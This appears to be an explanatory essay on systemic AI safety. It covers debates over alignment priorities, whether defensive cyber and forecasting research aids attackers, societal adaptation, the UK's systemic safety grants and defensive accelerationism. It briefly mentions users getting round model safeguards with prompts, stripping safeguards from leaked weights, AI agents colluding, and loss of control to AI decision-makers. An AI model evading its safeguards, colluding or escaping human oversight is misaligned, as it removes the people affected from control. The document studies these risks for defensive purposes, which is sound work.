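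In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano questioned the claim that making systems more reliable only brings their release forward. That would be true if companies released a product as soon as it reached a fixed level of reliability. But they might weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case better safety techniques would make the product safer at release as well as bringing the release forward. Critch later confirmed that he had assumed something close to a fixed level, because he thought reliability dominated deployment decisions in practice.

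Christiano also thought Critch had overlooked the ordinary case for alignment. AI systems may competently do things that no one wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to let that happen. He suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the risks were, and said that an argument about their relative size would do the most to change his mind.

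Critch's later answer confirmed this. He thought existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Giving everyone a more powerful agent, he wrote, could simply speed society towards something destructive. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society, for instance by being transparent and visibly fair, and thought this was necessary to bring existential risk below 3 per cent or even 1 per cent.

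In the ten-point example, Critch would add a third category for harm from interactions among systems that each do what their users want, and he would give it the most points. Rohin Shah, another commenter, would have given it fewer. Shah had estimated a 10 per cent risk of existentially bad alignment failures if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing to prevent them, and he was much more optimistic than Critch about ordinary governance. Vanessa Kosoy added that the right priority depends on whether work on society must wait for progress on alignment. The exchange shows precisely where they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement because none of them derived an estimate from data.

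### Who should repair institutions

Christiano also cared about the world around AI, and in the same comments he named two things worth doing. The first was to improve institutions directly, in anticipation of the changes AI would bring. He considered this among the most important ways to make the world better. The second was to make AI relatively more capable at tasks that help guide society in a good direction, which is close to the 2021 agenda's idea of ML for decision-making. Apart from alignment, he ranked this among the most important research for improving AI's impact.

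But he didn't think computer scientists were the best people for either job. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, gave a practical reason to agree. Such a company has to document every step of development and quality control, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same rules on makers of powerful AI without any technical innovation. If Holtman is right, the obstacle to oversight is a lack of political will, which a new ML tool won't fix.

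Critch conceded part of the point. He thought existing legal norms were much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively propose. He recommended directing more resources to the parts of computer science that deal most carefully with social values, chiefly computational social choice.

Sammy Martin, a commenter who was doing research in that area, described a more definite role for ML researchers. By studying how AI agents behave in social dilemmas, they might discover that the agents tend to coordinate in a damaging way that a particular regulation could prevent. A lawyer or political scientist would be unlikely to discover this alone. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to assume AI needs only the reforms that good government needs anyway.

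## The case that defensive research can arm attackers and speed the race

Other critics of systemic safety worry mainly that it does harm. Research meant to protect software or improve forecasts may also help attackers, make AI systems more capable in general, or give companies and governments a reason to hurry. These harms arise in different ways, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

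### The same skill finds and exploits flaws

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program before they can fix or exploit it, so a model that finds flaws in code helps both. Research that improves the model for defenders also helps attackers once they have a copy or can build their own.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) summarises factors that Shevlane and Dafoe use to judge whether publishing something favours attack or defence. Publication helps attackers less if they would probably have had the knowledge anyway, and it helps defenders less if their solutions are hard to spread. On this analysis, publishing ordinary software often favours defence. Releasing an AI model leans more towards attack, though that conclusion is tentative.

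Supporters of systemic safety recognized early that defensive research could help attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that attackers might come to have many options that cost almost nothing, as people who attack ML models already did. Offensive and defensive security would then be less alike, so the researchers preferred "clearly defensive" techniques. Woodside and Hendrycks considered detectors of malicious programs acceptable, but not automated penetration testers, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. They also recorded criticisms of the area, including that it would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work that creates new attack capability, and that funders should explore it before committing much money.

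A program that recognises suspicious traffic is fairly clearly defensive because it can't break into anything, although attackers who obtain a copy can study what it misses. Automatic patching tools are harder to classify because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and their makers have to check that the flaw is real and that the repair works. The 2021 agenda recommends such tools, so it can't have been meant to exclude everything an attacker could use.

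Some security researchers reject the line altogether. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) says that usable defences arguably come only from real research on offence, because developers need to know which bugs are dangerous and how attackers would get around a new protection. If so, a funder who applied the criterion strictly would get weaker defences. A looser criterion might cover what researchers release and to whom. For example, they could keep a flaw-finding model private, run it themselves, and send finished fixes to the software's maintainers. This would keep the model from attackers for a while, but it wouldn't stop them from building a similar one.

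### Better prediction may mean better AI

Forecasting research meant to make leaders more prudent could also speed up the AI race that they have to manage. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded the objection that "the essence of intelligence is prediction". A model that forecasts wars and elections well may need to weigh evidence and reason about causes, and those abilities are also useful for planning, research and many other things.

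Woodside and Hendrycks replied that forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related, and that even clever people find exceptional forecasting hard to learn. This evidence is about people and may not apply to models. Their better reply is that much of the work is engineering that doesn't change the underlying model. A team that gives an existing model recent news and scores its probabilities adds little to general capability. But training the model to reason better might improve the forecasts more, and a team that wants good forecasts will be tempted to do it.

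Researchers in cyberdefense face the same temptation, since better reasoning and the ability to read longer stretches of code would help a model analyse programs. In cooperative AI, the corresponding worry is that agents learn to collude. Some methods could also make agents better at games in general. Woodside and Hendrycks preferred to give agents a disposition to cooperate, which they thought would have fewer side effects.

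The proposal to discourage work that advances general capability depends on somebody noticing when it does. Ren and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability, and doing the same for forecasting could help a little. A close correlation would give researchers reason to suspect that forecasting work advances general capability. But it would show only that more capable models forecast better, while the objection is that forecasting research may make models more capable.

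### "We need it for defence"

Defensive research can also speed up the race by supplying an argument for it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe something similar in military AI. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI faster and with lower safety thresholds.

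Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped create modern risk analysis during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no society has settled such thresholds for AI, so the developers are choosing their own.

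They also think the hurry is self-defeating, because large general-purpose models give an adversary more ways into the military systems that use them. For example, they cite Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their inherent security weaknesses.

The argument is about military AI, so applying it to cyberdefense relies on analogy. An AI company might say that attackers will soon have models that find flaws quickly, that defenders need a stronger model before then, and that regulators therefore shouldn't delay it. A rival can say the same, and each new model then becomes a reason to build the next. The "clearly defensive" criterion doesn't prevent this, because a company can justify training a powerful general model by citing the harmless intrusion detector that runs on it.

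Still, the argument may be sincere and correct. If attackers will have a strong tool by a certain date whatever anyone else does, a careful developer who stops work leaves defenders worse off. Much depends on whether the developer's own work brings that date forward, through theft, imitation or competition. Even a real defensive need is mainly a reason to give the tool to defenders early, and a poor reason to test it less or sell it to everyone.

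### How the balance changes with investment

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with how much it costs to prevent it. Writers also use the term for other things, such as the damage attacks do or how stable a rivalry is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal either way is to push it further towards defence. The objection to defensive research is also about shifts in the balance, since a tool could make attacks easier even if defenders still won most of the time.

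Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are random. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

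Zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. But the number of flaws is finite, so once the defender has found more than half, further searching by both sides shrinks the set that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, as Germany went around the French Maginot Line in the Second World War, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first.

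Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to be an exception to this pattern, and to keep getting harder as both sides buy more missiles. The defender can't close every gap by adding interceptors, as it could by completing a wall. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100.

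Better flaw-finding tools act like extra effort by both sides, so they might help attackers for some years before they help defenders. Nobody knows N for a real system, so it is hard to say when defenders would start to benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If so, real software would be near the top of the table, where more searching favours attack.

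The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders reach the favourable outcome only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that the analysis assumes defenders will invest at all. Many companies spend little on security because attackers have so far had little reason to target them, and cheaper attacks could give attackers a reason before the companies respond.

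### A head start for defenders

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw that both sides find is harmless, as if the defender repaired it immediately. They therefore expect defenders to gain if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. But repairs take time, and attackers can exploit a flaw they know about until users install the fix.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw, attackers rediscover it at a constant rate of r a month, and users have the fix installed after F months. The chance that attackers have not found it by then is exp(−rF), so the chance that they exploit it first is:

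1 − exp(−rF)

At r = 0.1, this is 26 per cent if the fix takes three months and 70 per cent if it takes twelve. The figure depends only on the product rF, so research that halves the time to a fix does not lower it if the research also doubles the attackers' rate.

Now suppose defenders get a new flaw-finding tool L months before attackers do, and attackers find nothing until then. The dangerous period shrinks from F to max(0, F − L). A four-month head start has these effects:

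| | Fix takes 3 months | Fix takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1, no head start | 26% | 70% |
| r = 0.1, four-month head start | 0% | 55% |
| r = 0.2, no head start | 45% | 91% |
| r = 0.2, four-month head start | 0% | 80% |

The zeros are optimistic because they depend on defenders finding every flaw on the first day. If defenders find flaws evenly over the four months, the chances at r = 0.1 are about 10 and 63 per cent. The model also assumes that attackers immediately use whatever they find, that every flaw can be fixed, and that every fix works. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a lead may not be enough where a capability inherently favours attack. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

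The assumption that r is constant is also doubtful, because publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) relays the argument that language models make it easier to build an attack from a fix or an announcement. Suppose maintainers take one month to write a fix, with r at 0.1, and users take two more to install it, with r at 0.5. The chance of exploitation is then 1 − exp(−1.1), or 67 per cent, although the process still takes three months.

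F can also grow as discovery speeds up. If a tool finds 50 flaws a month and the staff can fix 20, the backlog after six months is 180, and a new flaw will wait nine months. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this in a network of connected systems, where overloaded staff also get worse at judging which flaws are urgent. It concludes that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence. Faster fixing alone may also be insufficient. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example in which AI speeds up both sides and patching keeps pace, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without limit.

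Leaving flaws alone is also risky. Suppose that without the new tool a flaw would stay in the code for five years, and attackers would discover it at a rate of 0.01 a month. Their chance of finding it in that time would be 45 per cent. If the tool raises their rate tenfold but lets defenders start on a fix at once, the chance is 26 per cent with a three-month fix and 70 per cent with a twelve-month one. With these invented numbers, the tool reduces the risk only if the fix takes less than six months.

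To decide whether a real tool passes that test, researchers would need to measure r before and after a fix appears, F in both slow and quick organisations, and how long a head start lasts before the tool leaks or a rival matches it. They would also need to estimate how long flaws would have survived without the tool.

The evidence for r and F is rough. Bagnall reports that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a free file-sharing program, reach its developers more than once. If all those repeats came within three months, r would be about 0.14, though honest reporters may not search for bugs the way attackers do. For F, Murphy and Stone cite a government survey in which only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of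 2026, so the table's percentages are probably far too high for a typical flaw.

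## Societal resilience and the UK's systemic AI safety grants

Defenders lose their head start once attackers can build, buy or steal a similar model. Advocates of societal resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite safeguards, so they want to prepare society to withstand harmful uses of AI.

### Why controls on models may weaken

Most proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI try to control which capabilities developers create or who can use them. For example, a company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep the model on its own servers and ban customers who misuse it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that these controls will work less well over time and that society must also adapt. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and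 how far they have spread. It compares this to adapting to climate change, which limits the damage from warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

Falling costs are one reason for their view. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in six years. A government trying to control models that capable would have to supervise ever smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable.

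Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, small teams that have a model's weights can cheaply remove them, and users find prompts that get round them. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Even controls that work have drawbacks. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might thwart a bioterrorist but could also hold back scientists who fight disease.

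The argument is stronger for capabilities that have existed for a few years than for the newest ones. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so controls on those companies can still delay the spread of new capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues accept this. They recommend releasing models in stages to give society longer to prepare, with defenders using the best models while everyone else has weaker ones.

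### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to more people (diffusion), someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on models act on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts on use, initial harm and impact.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails aimed at particular employees. Suppose the target is an arms manufacturer. If an employee falls for an email, the criminal gets into the company's systems and sells its secrets to a foreign state, which may copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses. Each kind of adaptation interrupts this plan at a different point:

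- Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely. The company could make staff names and contact details harder to find. Punishing attackers also counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters others.
- Defence makes the initial harm less likely when somebody tries anyway. The company could train its staff to spot such emails, and give very few of them access to sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
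- Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has got in. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, and governments could discourage staff with relevant know-how from working for the foreign state.

A simplified calculation shows how the three combine:

Expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve a different factor, expected harm falls to an eighth. But if cheap models would have increased attempts tenfold without these measures, expected harm is still 1.25 times its original level. Adaptation therefore has to keep improving as long as the capability keeps spreading.

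Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to three risks. They offer the measures as illustrations and don't judge how well each would work.

| Risk | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-generated media | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Record where authentic media come from; teach voters to judge what they see | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
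| Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | Agree on international prosecution; detect intruders early | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share warnings | Keep backup power; rehearse restarting the grid |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human oversight; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; share incident reports |

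The remedy for loss of control, removing the AI system from its role, is the least convincing entry. Removal is possible only if people still have the power to do it, and by this stage of the chain they may not. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that the ability to cope might be zero in this case. Adaptation is better suited to harms that a society can survive and learn from.

Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, and learning is central to it. A resilient society can repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. Britain and other countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Societies may have much less time to respond to AI, and its role in a harm is often harder to trace than that of smoking.

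### The British grants

The British government became a prominent funder of this kind of work. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced a grant programme worth up to £8.5 million (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, would run the programme.

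The AI Security Institute defines systemic AI safety as a field that aims to understand and reduce the wider societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". This includes assessing and reducing the vulnerability of infrastructure, such as a power grid, to cyberattacks. The institute cites Bernardi and colleagues as one of its sources.

Applications opened on 15 October 2024. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, with the rest of the money to follow in later phases. Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan, said that he was focused on speeding up the adoption of AI, and that this depended on public trust. The programme was therefore meant both to protect people from AI and to make them more willing to use it.

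More than 300 applications arrived, as the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* records. Over 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, about one applicant in fifteen. Five of the projects give an idea of the range:

- At the University of Oxford, Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi set out to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi says such agents already send emails and make banking transactions, and that the team would look for ways to attack them as well as ways to defend them.
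- Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, proposed to build AI that helps people with hard choices. Hawes pointed out that people already consult AI about life-changing decisions, although its designers did not build it to engage with what makes those decisions hard.
- Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder.
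- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham worked on procedures for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them.
- Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at the University of Edinburgh placed AI agents in competitive and cooperative games. One question for this line of work was whether collusion could emerge without any designer intending it.

The grants funded 12 months of exploratory work, and a second phase was supposed to follow. An updated version of *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, a post by the consultancy BABL AI, claims that the government confirmed the second phase in July 2025. But that September, the AI Security Institute's grants page did not mention one. It listed the systemic grants as closed, with 20 projects under way, and invited applications to the Challenge Fund, a separate scheme offering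 £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security more generally. On this evidence, the second phase remains unconfirmed. The first was small compared with the £27 million that the institute's Alignment Project had attracted by February 2026.

The AI Security Institute has continued to work on the subject, however. *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for the institute's Societal Resilience Team: overreliance on AI for critical decisions such as managing an energy grid, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets where AI agents trade. The team maps where people use AI, assesses who is most at risk, builds systems to monitor the risks and tests possible solutions. It also directs outside researchers in these areas to the Challenge Fund.

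The AI Security Institute believes it lacks reliable data on how people use advanced AI. To show what tasks AI agents carry out, it published an analysis of 177,000 tools for them in March 2026. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, also includes research on societal resilience.

### How the British meaning differs

The 2021 agenda proposed using machine learning to reduce hazards that make AI systems fail or let someone misdirect them. The British programme is mainly about harm that AI may do to society. According to the UK government's *Systemic Safety Grants* notice, it was open to researchers "in every field and at every career stage".

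The Turing Institute's project on disinformation fits the British meaning of systemic safety but not the 2021 one. If someone generates a fake video of an attack and a riot follows, the AI system that made the video has worked as its user wanted. The best response might be a faster statement from the police, which involves no machine learning.

A forecasting model that helps generals judge whether a rival's military exercise is the start of an invasion would fit the 2021 agenda but not the British programme, because the danger comes from human misjudgement and AI is only the proposed remedy.

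Some projects belong to both. At least three of the 20 deal with how AI agents compete or cooperate, which Woodside and Hendrycks would recognise as cooperative AI. Other projects are harder to place. At Imperial College London, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi worked on running AI models confidentially and in separate compartments. This secures the software around a model, a central concern of the 2021 agenda, but mostly through conventional computer security. The project on hard choices is difficult to place for a different reason. The institute had excluded work that simply improves a model, yet Hawes and Chang planned to build a better kind of decision-support AI. The boundary between a model and its surroundings is unclear when a project tries to fix how an AI system deals with people.

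These differences affect how to judge the grants. A forecasting tool that meets the aims of the 2021 agenda should eventually produce better forecasts. Macrae's procedures for investigating incidents would prove useful only after an incident, and only if the organisations involved used them.

### Uneven and largely untested

A broader assessment of resilience appears in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence that over 100 experts contributed to, with nominees from more than 30 countries. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort protective measures by what they do for a society that faces a shock. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, they give these examples:

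- Resist: require a second proof of identity at login, and regularly check systems for flaws.
- Absorb: divide the network so that an infection can't spread, while backup systems keep essential services running.
- Recover: rebuild computers from offline copies without paying a ransom.
- Adapt: reward organisations for better security, and have them report incidents so that others can learn.

"Adapt" is narrower here than in the work of Bernardi and colleagues, who would count all four as adaptation.

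Bengio and colleagues conclude that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". For example, plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. They found little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI risks, and they took their examples from precedents that did not involve AI. This matters less for offline backups, which restore a hospital's files in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware, than for detectors of fake video. A detector's past success is a poor guide to how well it will work next year, because it has to keep pace with the models that make the videos.

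A safety measure can work as intended and still not help if something it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital with excellent backups might still have to close if an attack on the local water company cut off the hospital's water. As with the trading programs in the Flash Crash, testing each organisation separately would miss this problem.

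Bengio and colleagues warn that defensive AI may accelerate attacks. They also expect too little investment in resilience, because its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it.

### Measuring resilience

Governments that want to spend more on resilience need a way to find their weak points. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose one based on indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things nobody can observe directly. They sort the indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources for responding immediately after a shock, such as cybersecurity staff and stockpiles of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training future specialists or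 screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The framework treats vulnerability and the ability to cope as separate factors in the risk equation, though they partly overlap. Gandhi and colleagues considered avoiding the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it made no meaningful response, but they decided that this would be too hard to measure.

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks. The trial pointed to possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, better compliance with security standards across government and more cybersecurity workers. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no ideal to compare it with and no scores for other countries. Some of the data were out of date, and some indicators are crude. For example, one suggested measure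 of a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of GitHub users there (GitHub is a website where programmers share code).

Gandhi and colleagues wisely did not combine the Australian indicators into a single score, since a country's ranking could depend on how the indicators were weighted. Suppose country A scores 8 out of 10 for coping and 3 for adaptive capacity, while country B scores 4 and 6. With equal weights, A leads by 5.5 to 5. If adaptive capacity counts double, B leads by about 5.3 to 4.7. Data on past AI shocks could help settle the weights, but there is very little. The framework also leaves out loss of control, which they thought researchers had not yet suitably defined.

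### An empty word, or somebody else's bill

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that resilience could become an "empty buzzword". Technology companies already use the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. The paper's more serious objection is that talk of resilience makes the spread of AI sound inevitable and leaves the public to adjust to whatever companies release.

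This objection partly applies to Bernardi and colleagues. They take the spread of AI as given, which is a reasonable way to study adaptation, but a minister or a company could easily treat the assumption as a fact. The paper's recommendations are more balanced and include testing before release and outside scrutiny of AI developers.

Who pays is a harder question. If a developer releases a tool that clones voices, and banks then have to buy software to detect cloned callers, the developer earns money from the tool while the banks and their customers pay for the defence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. They list legal liability and insurance among the ways to change this, but take no position on how much governments should pay.

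Simons and colleagues respond by applying the same framework to companies, which puts some of the responsibility back on them. A company that sells AI agents widely adds to society's vulnerability, because more people depend on them. It can add to coping capacity by giving customers tools that reveal failures quickly, and to adaptive capacity by restricting the use of agents in critical work or reporting failures so that others can avoid them. They tested the approach on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what the company promises than of what its customers experience.

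The original framework could also shift the burden of protection from developers to countries, an effect its designers do not discuss. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers might give less priority to a model's ability to support cyberattacks in a country that is resilient to them. If a country spent heavily on defence, developers could then relax their safeguards there, which would offset some of the protection it had paid for. Other countries might also be affected, because someone in a well-defended country could use the less restricted model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

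## Defensive accelerationism: building protective technology first

Bernardi and colleagues took the spread of AI capabilities as given and asked how society could adapt. Defensive accelerationists, who usually call their view d/acc, also want to change the order in which technologies arrive. They would speed up the development of air filters, secure software and fact-checking tools so that people are protected before attacks become easy to carry out.

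The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His first essay on the subject, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. Andreessen wanted more enthusiasm for technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

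The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The last of these means speeding up some technologies relative to others.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four domains, two concerned with physical things and two with information:

- Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that help people live without long ones.
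- Biological defence protects people from pandemics, with better ventilation, tests, vaccines and masks.
- Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as misinformation. He admires Community Notes, a Twitter feature that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

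The case for defence is partly political, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. Buterin suggests that Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a political system that leaves many decisions to cantons and referendums, while the open Eurasian steppes favoured centralised rule.

A few chosen examples can't establish a rule, and Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), contains a counterexample. He rejects the kind of defence that medieval lords had in their castles, which protected their owners very well but also gave them power. Defence therefore doesn't guarantee freedom, and a supporter of d/acc also has to ask who will control a protective technology.

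### What to speed up and what to delay

Buterin traces the core of d/acc to an older principle, differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the main passage. Bostrom thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence when it arrived. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

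Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the principle for governments and other funders. They start from climate change, where low-emission technologies reduce a risk that older technologies create. A funder using their approach would consider all the technologies that affect a particular risk. For an engineered pandemic, a technique that makes viruses spread more easily increases the risk. An air filter is a defensive technology. Screening software built into a DNA synthesiser is a safety technology, because it makes the risky machine safer. A laboratory method that answers the same question without using a live virus is a substitute. The funder might delay the technique that increases the risk and advance the other three technologies.

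This works only if the funder can predict what a technology will do and can influence its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, they note that delaying a technology is harder when many independent groups are making progress. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, renames the approach but keeps both conditions.

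| | Speed up | Delay | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Vaccines, sensors, surveillance, superintelligence | Biological weapons and other dangerous technologies | Useful for enforcing rules |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | Defensive, safety and substitute technologies | Technologies that increase a given risk | International coordination may be the best way to delay some technologies |
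| Buterin | Defences that don't hand more power to a central authority | Advanced AI, if the danger becomes acute | Often a source of risk itself |

In practice, these views can differ widely on surveillance. In 2002, Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it could help governments enforce necessary regulation. Buterin fears that AI surveillance would let a small elite keep control of a country permanently. The two might disagree about whether to fund a company that builds cameras to spot terrorists.

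Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that "defensive" is defined well enough to guide funding. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence users' minds. Nielsen found that some people considered these interfaces obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. He recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds regularly review such judgements.

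Buterin accepts that there are unclear cases, but replies that "freedom" has them too and is still a useful principle. This is a good answer for air filters, which hardly anyone would call a weapon. It is less convincing for brain-computer interfaces, because they are central to his long-term plan for superintelligence, in which he hopes people will keep control by joining their minds ever more closely to AI.

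### The overlap with systemic safety

The 2023 essay credits Bostrom's principle and does not mention the 2021 agenda, so d/acc probably resembles systemic safety because the two address similar problems. Both aim for more secure computers, better forecasts and more cooperation. But d/acc also covers food supply, pandemics and satellite internet, and many of its tools contain no machine learning, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

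The 2021 agenda and Buterin's proposals would also help different people. The agenda describes ML systems that would advise political leaders and military commanders, while Buterin prefers prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and anyone can see the odds. For cooperation, he recommends pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement among people who disagree, whereas cooperative AI researchers mostly study AI agents.

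Buterin's distrust of powerful institutions explains much of this. He blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, and thinks militaries are the most likely actors to cause an AI catastrophe. He would have reason to worry about a forecasting tool that only generals can use, even though it might count as progress in systemic safety.

He is also less interested in whether defensive work helps align models. He argues that d/acc would be good policy even if fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded. This makes it easier to recruit people who don't share those fears, but it also means a successful d/acc project may do little about misalignment.

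### Grants and start-ups

Much of the early money went to biological defence. Balvi, a funding organisation that began with an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, requires its projects to be open source. The grants Buterin lists include air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, cheap molecular tests, vaccines, and EPIWATCH, which looks for signs of epidemics in public data. Balvi has also funded research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air. A sister organisation, CryptoRelief, responded to the Covid crisis and then began building up medical research in India.

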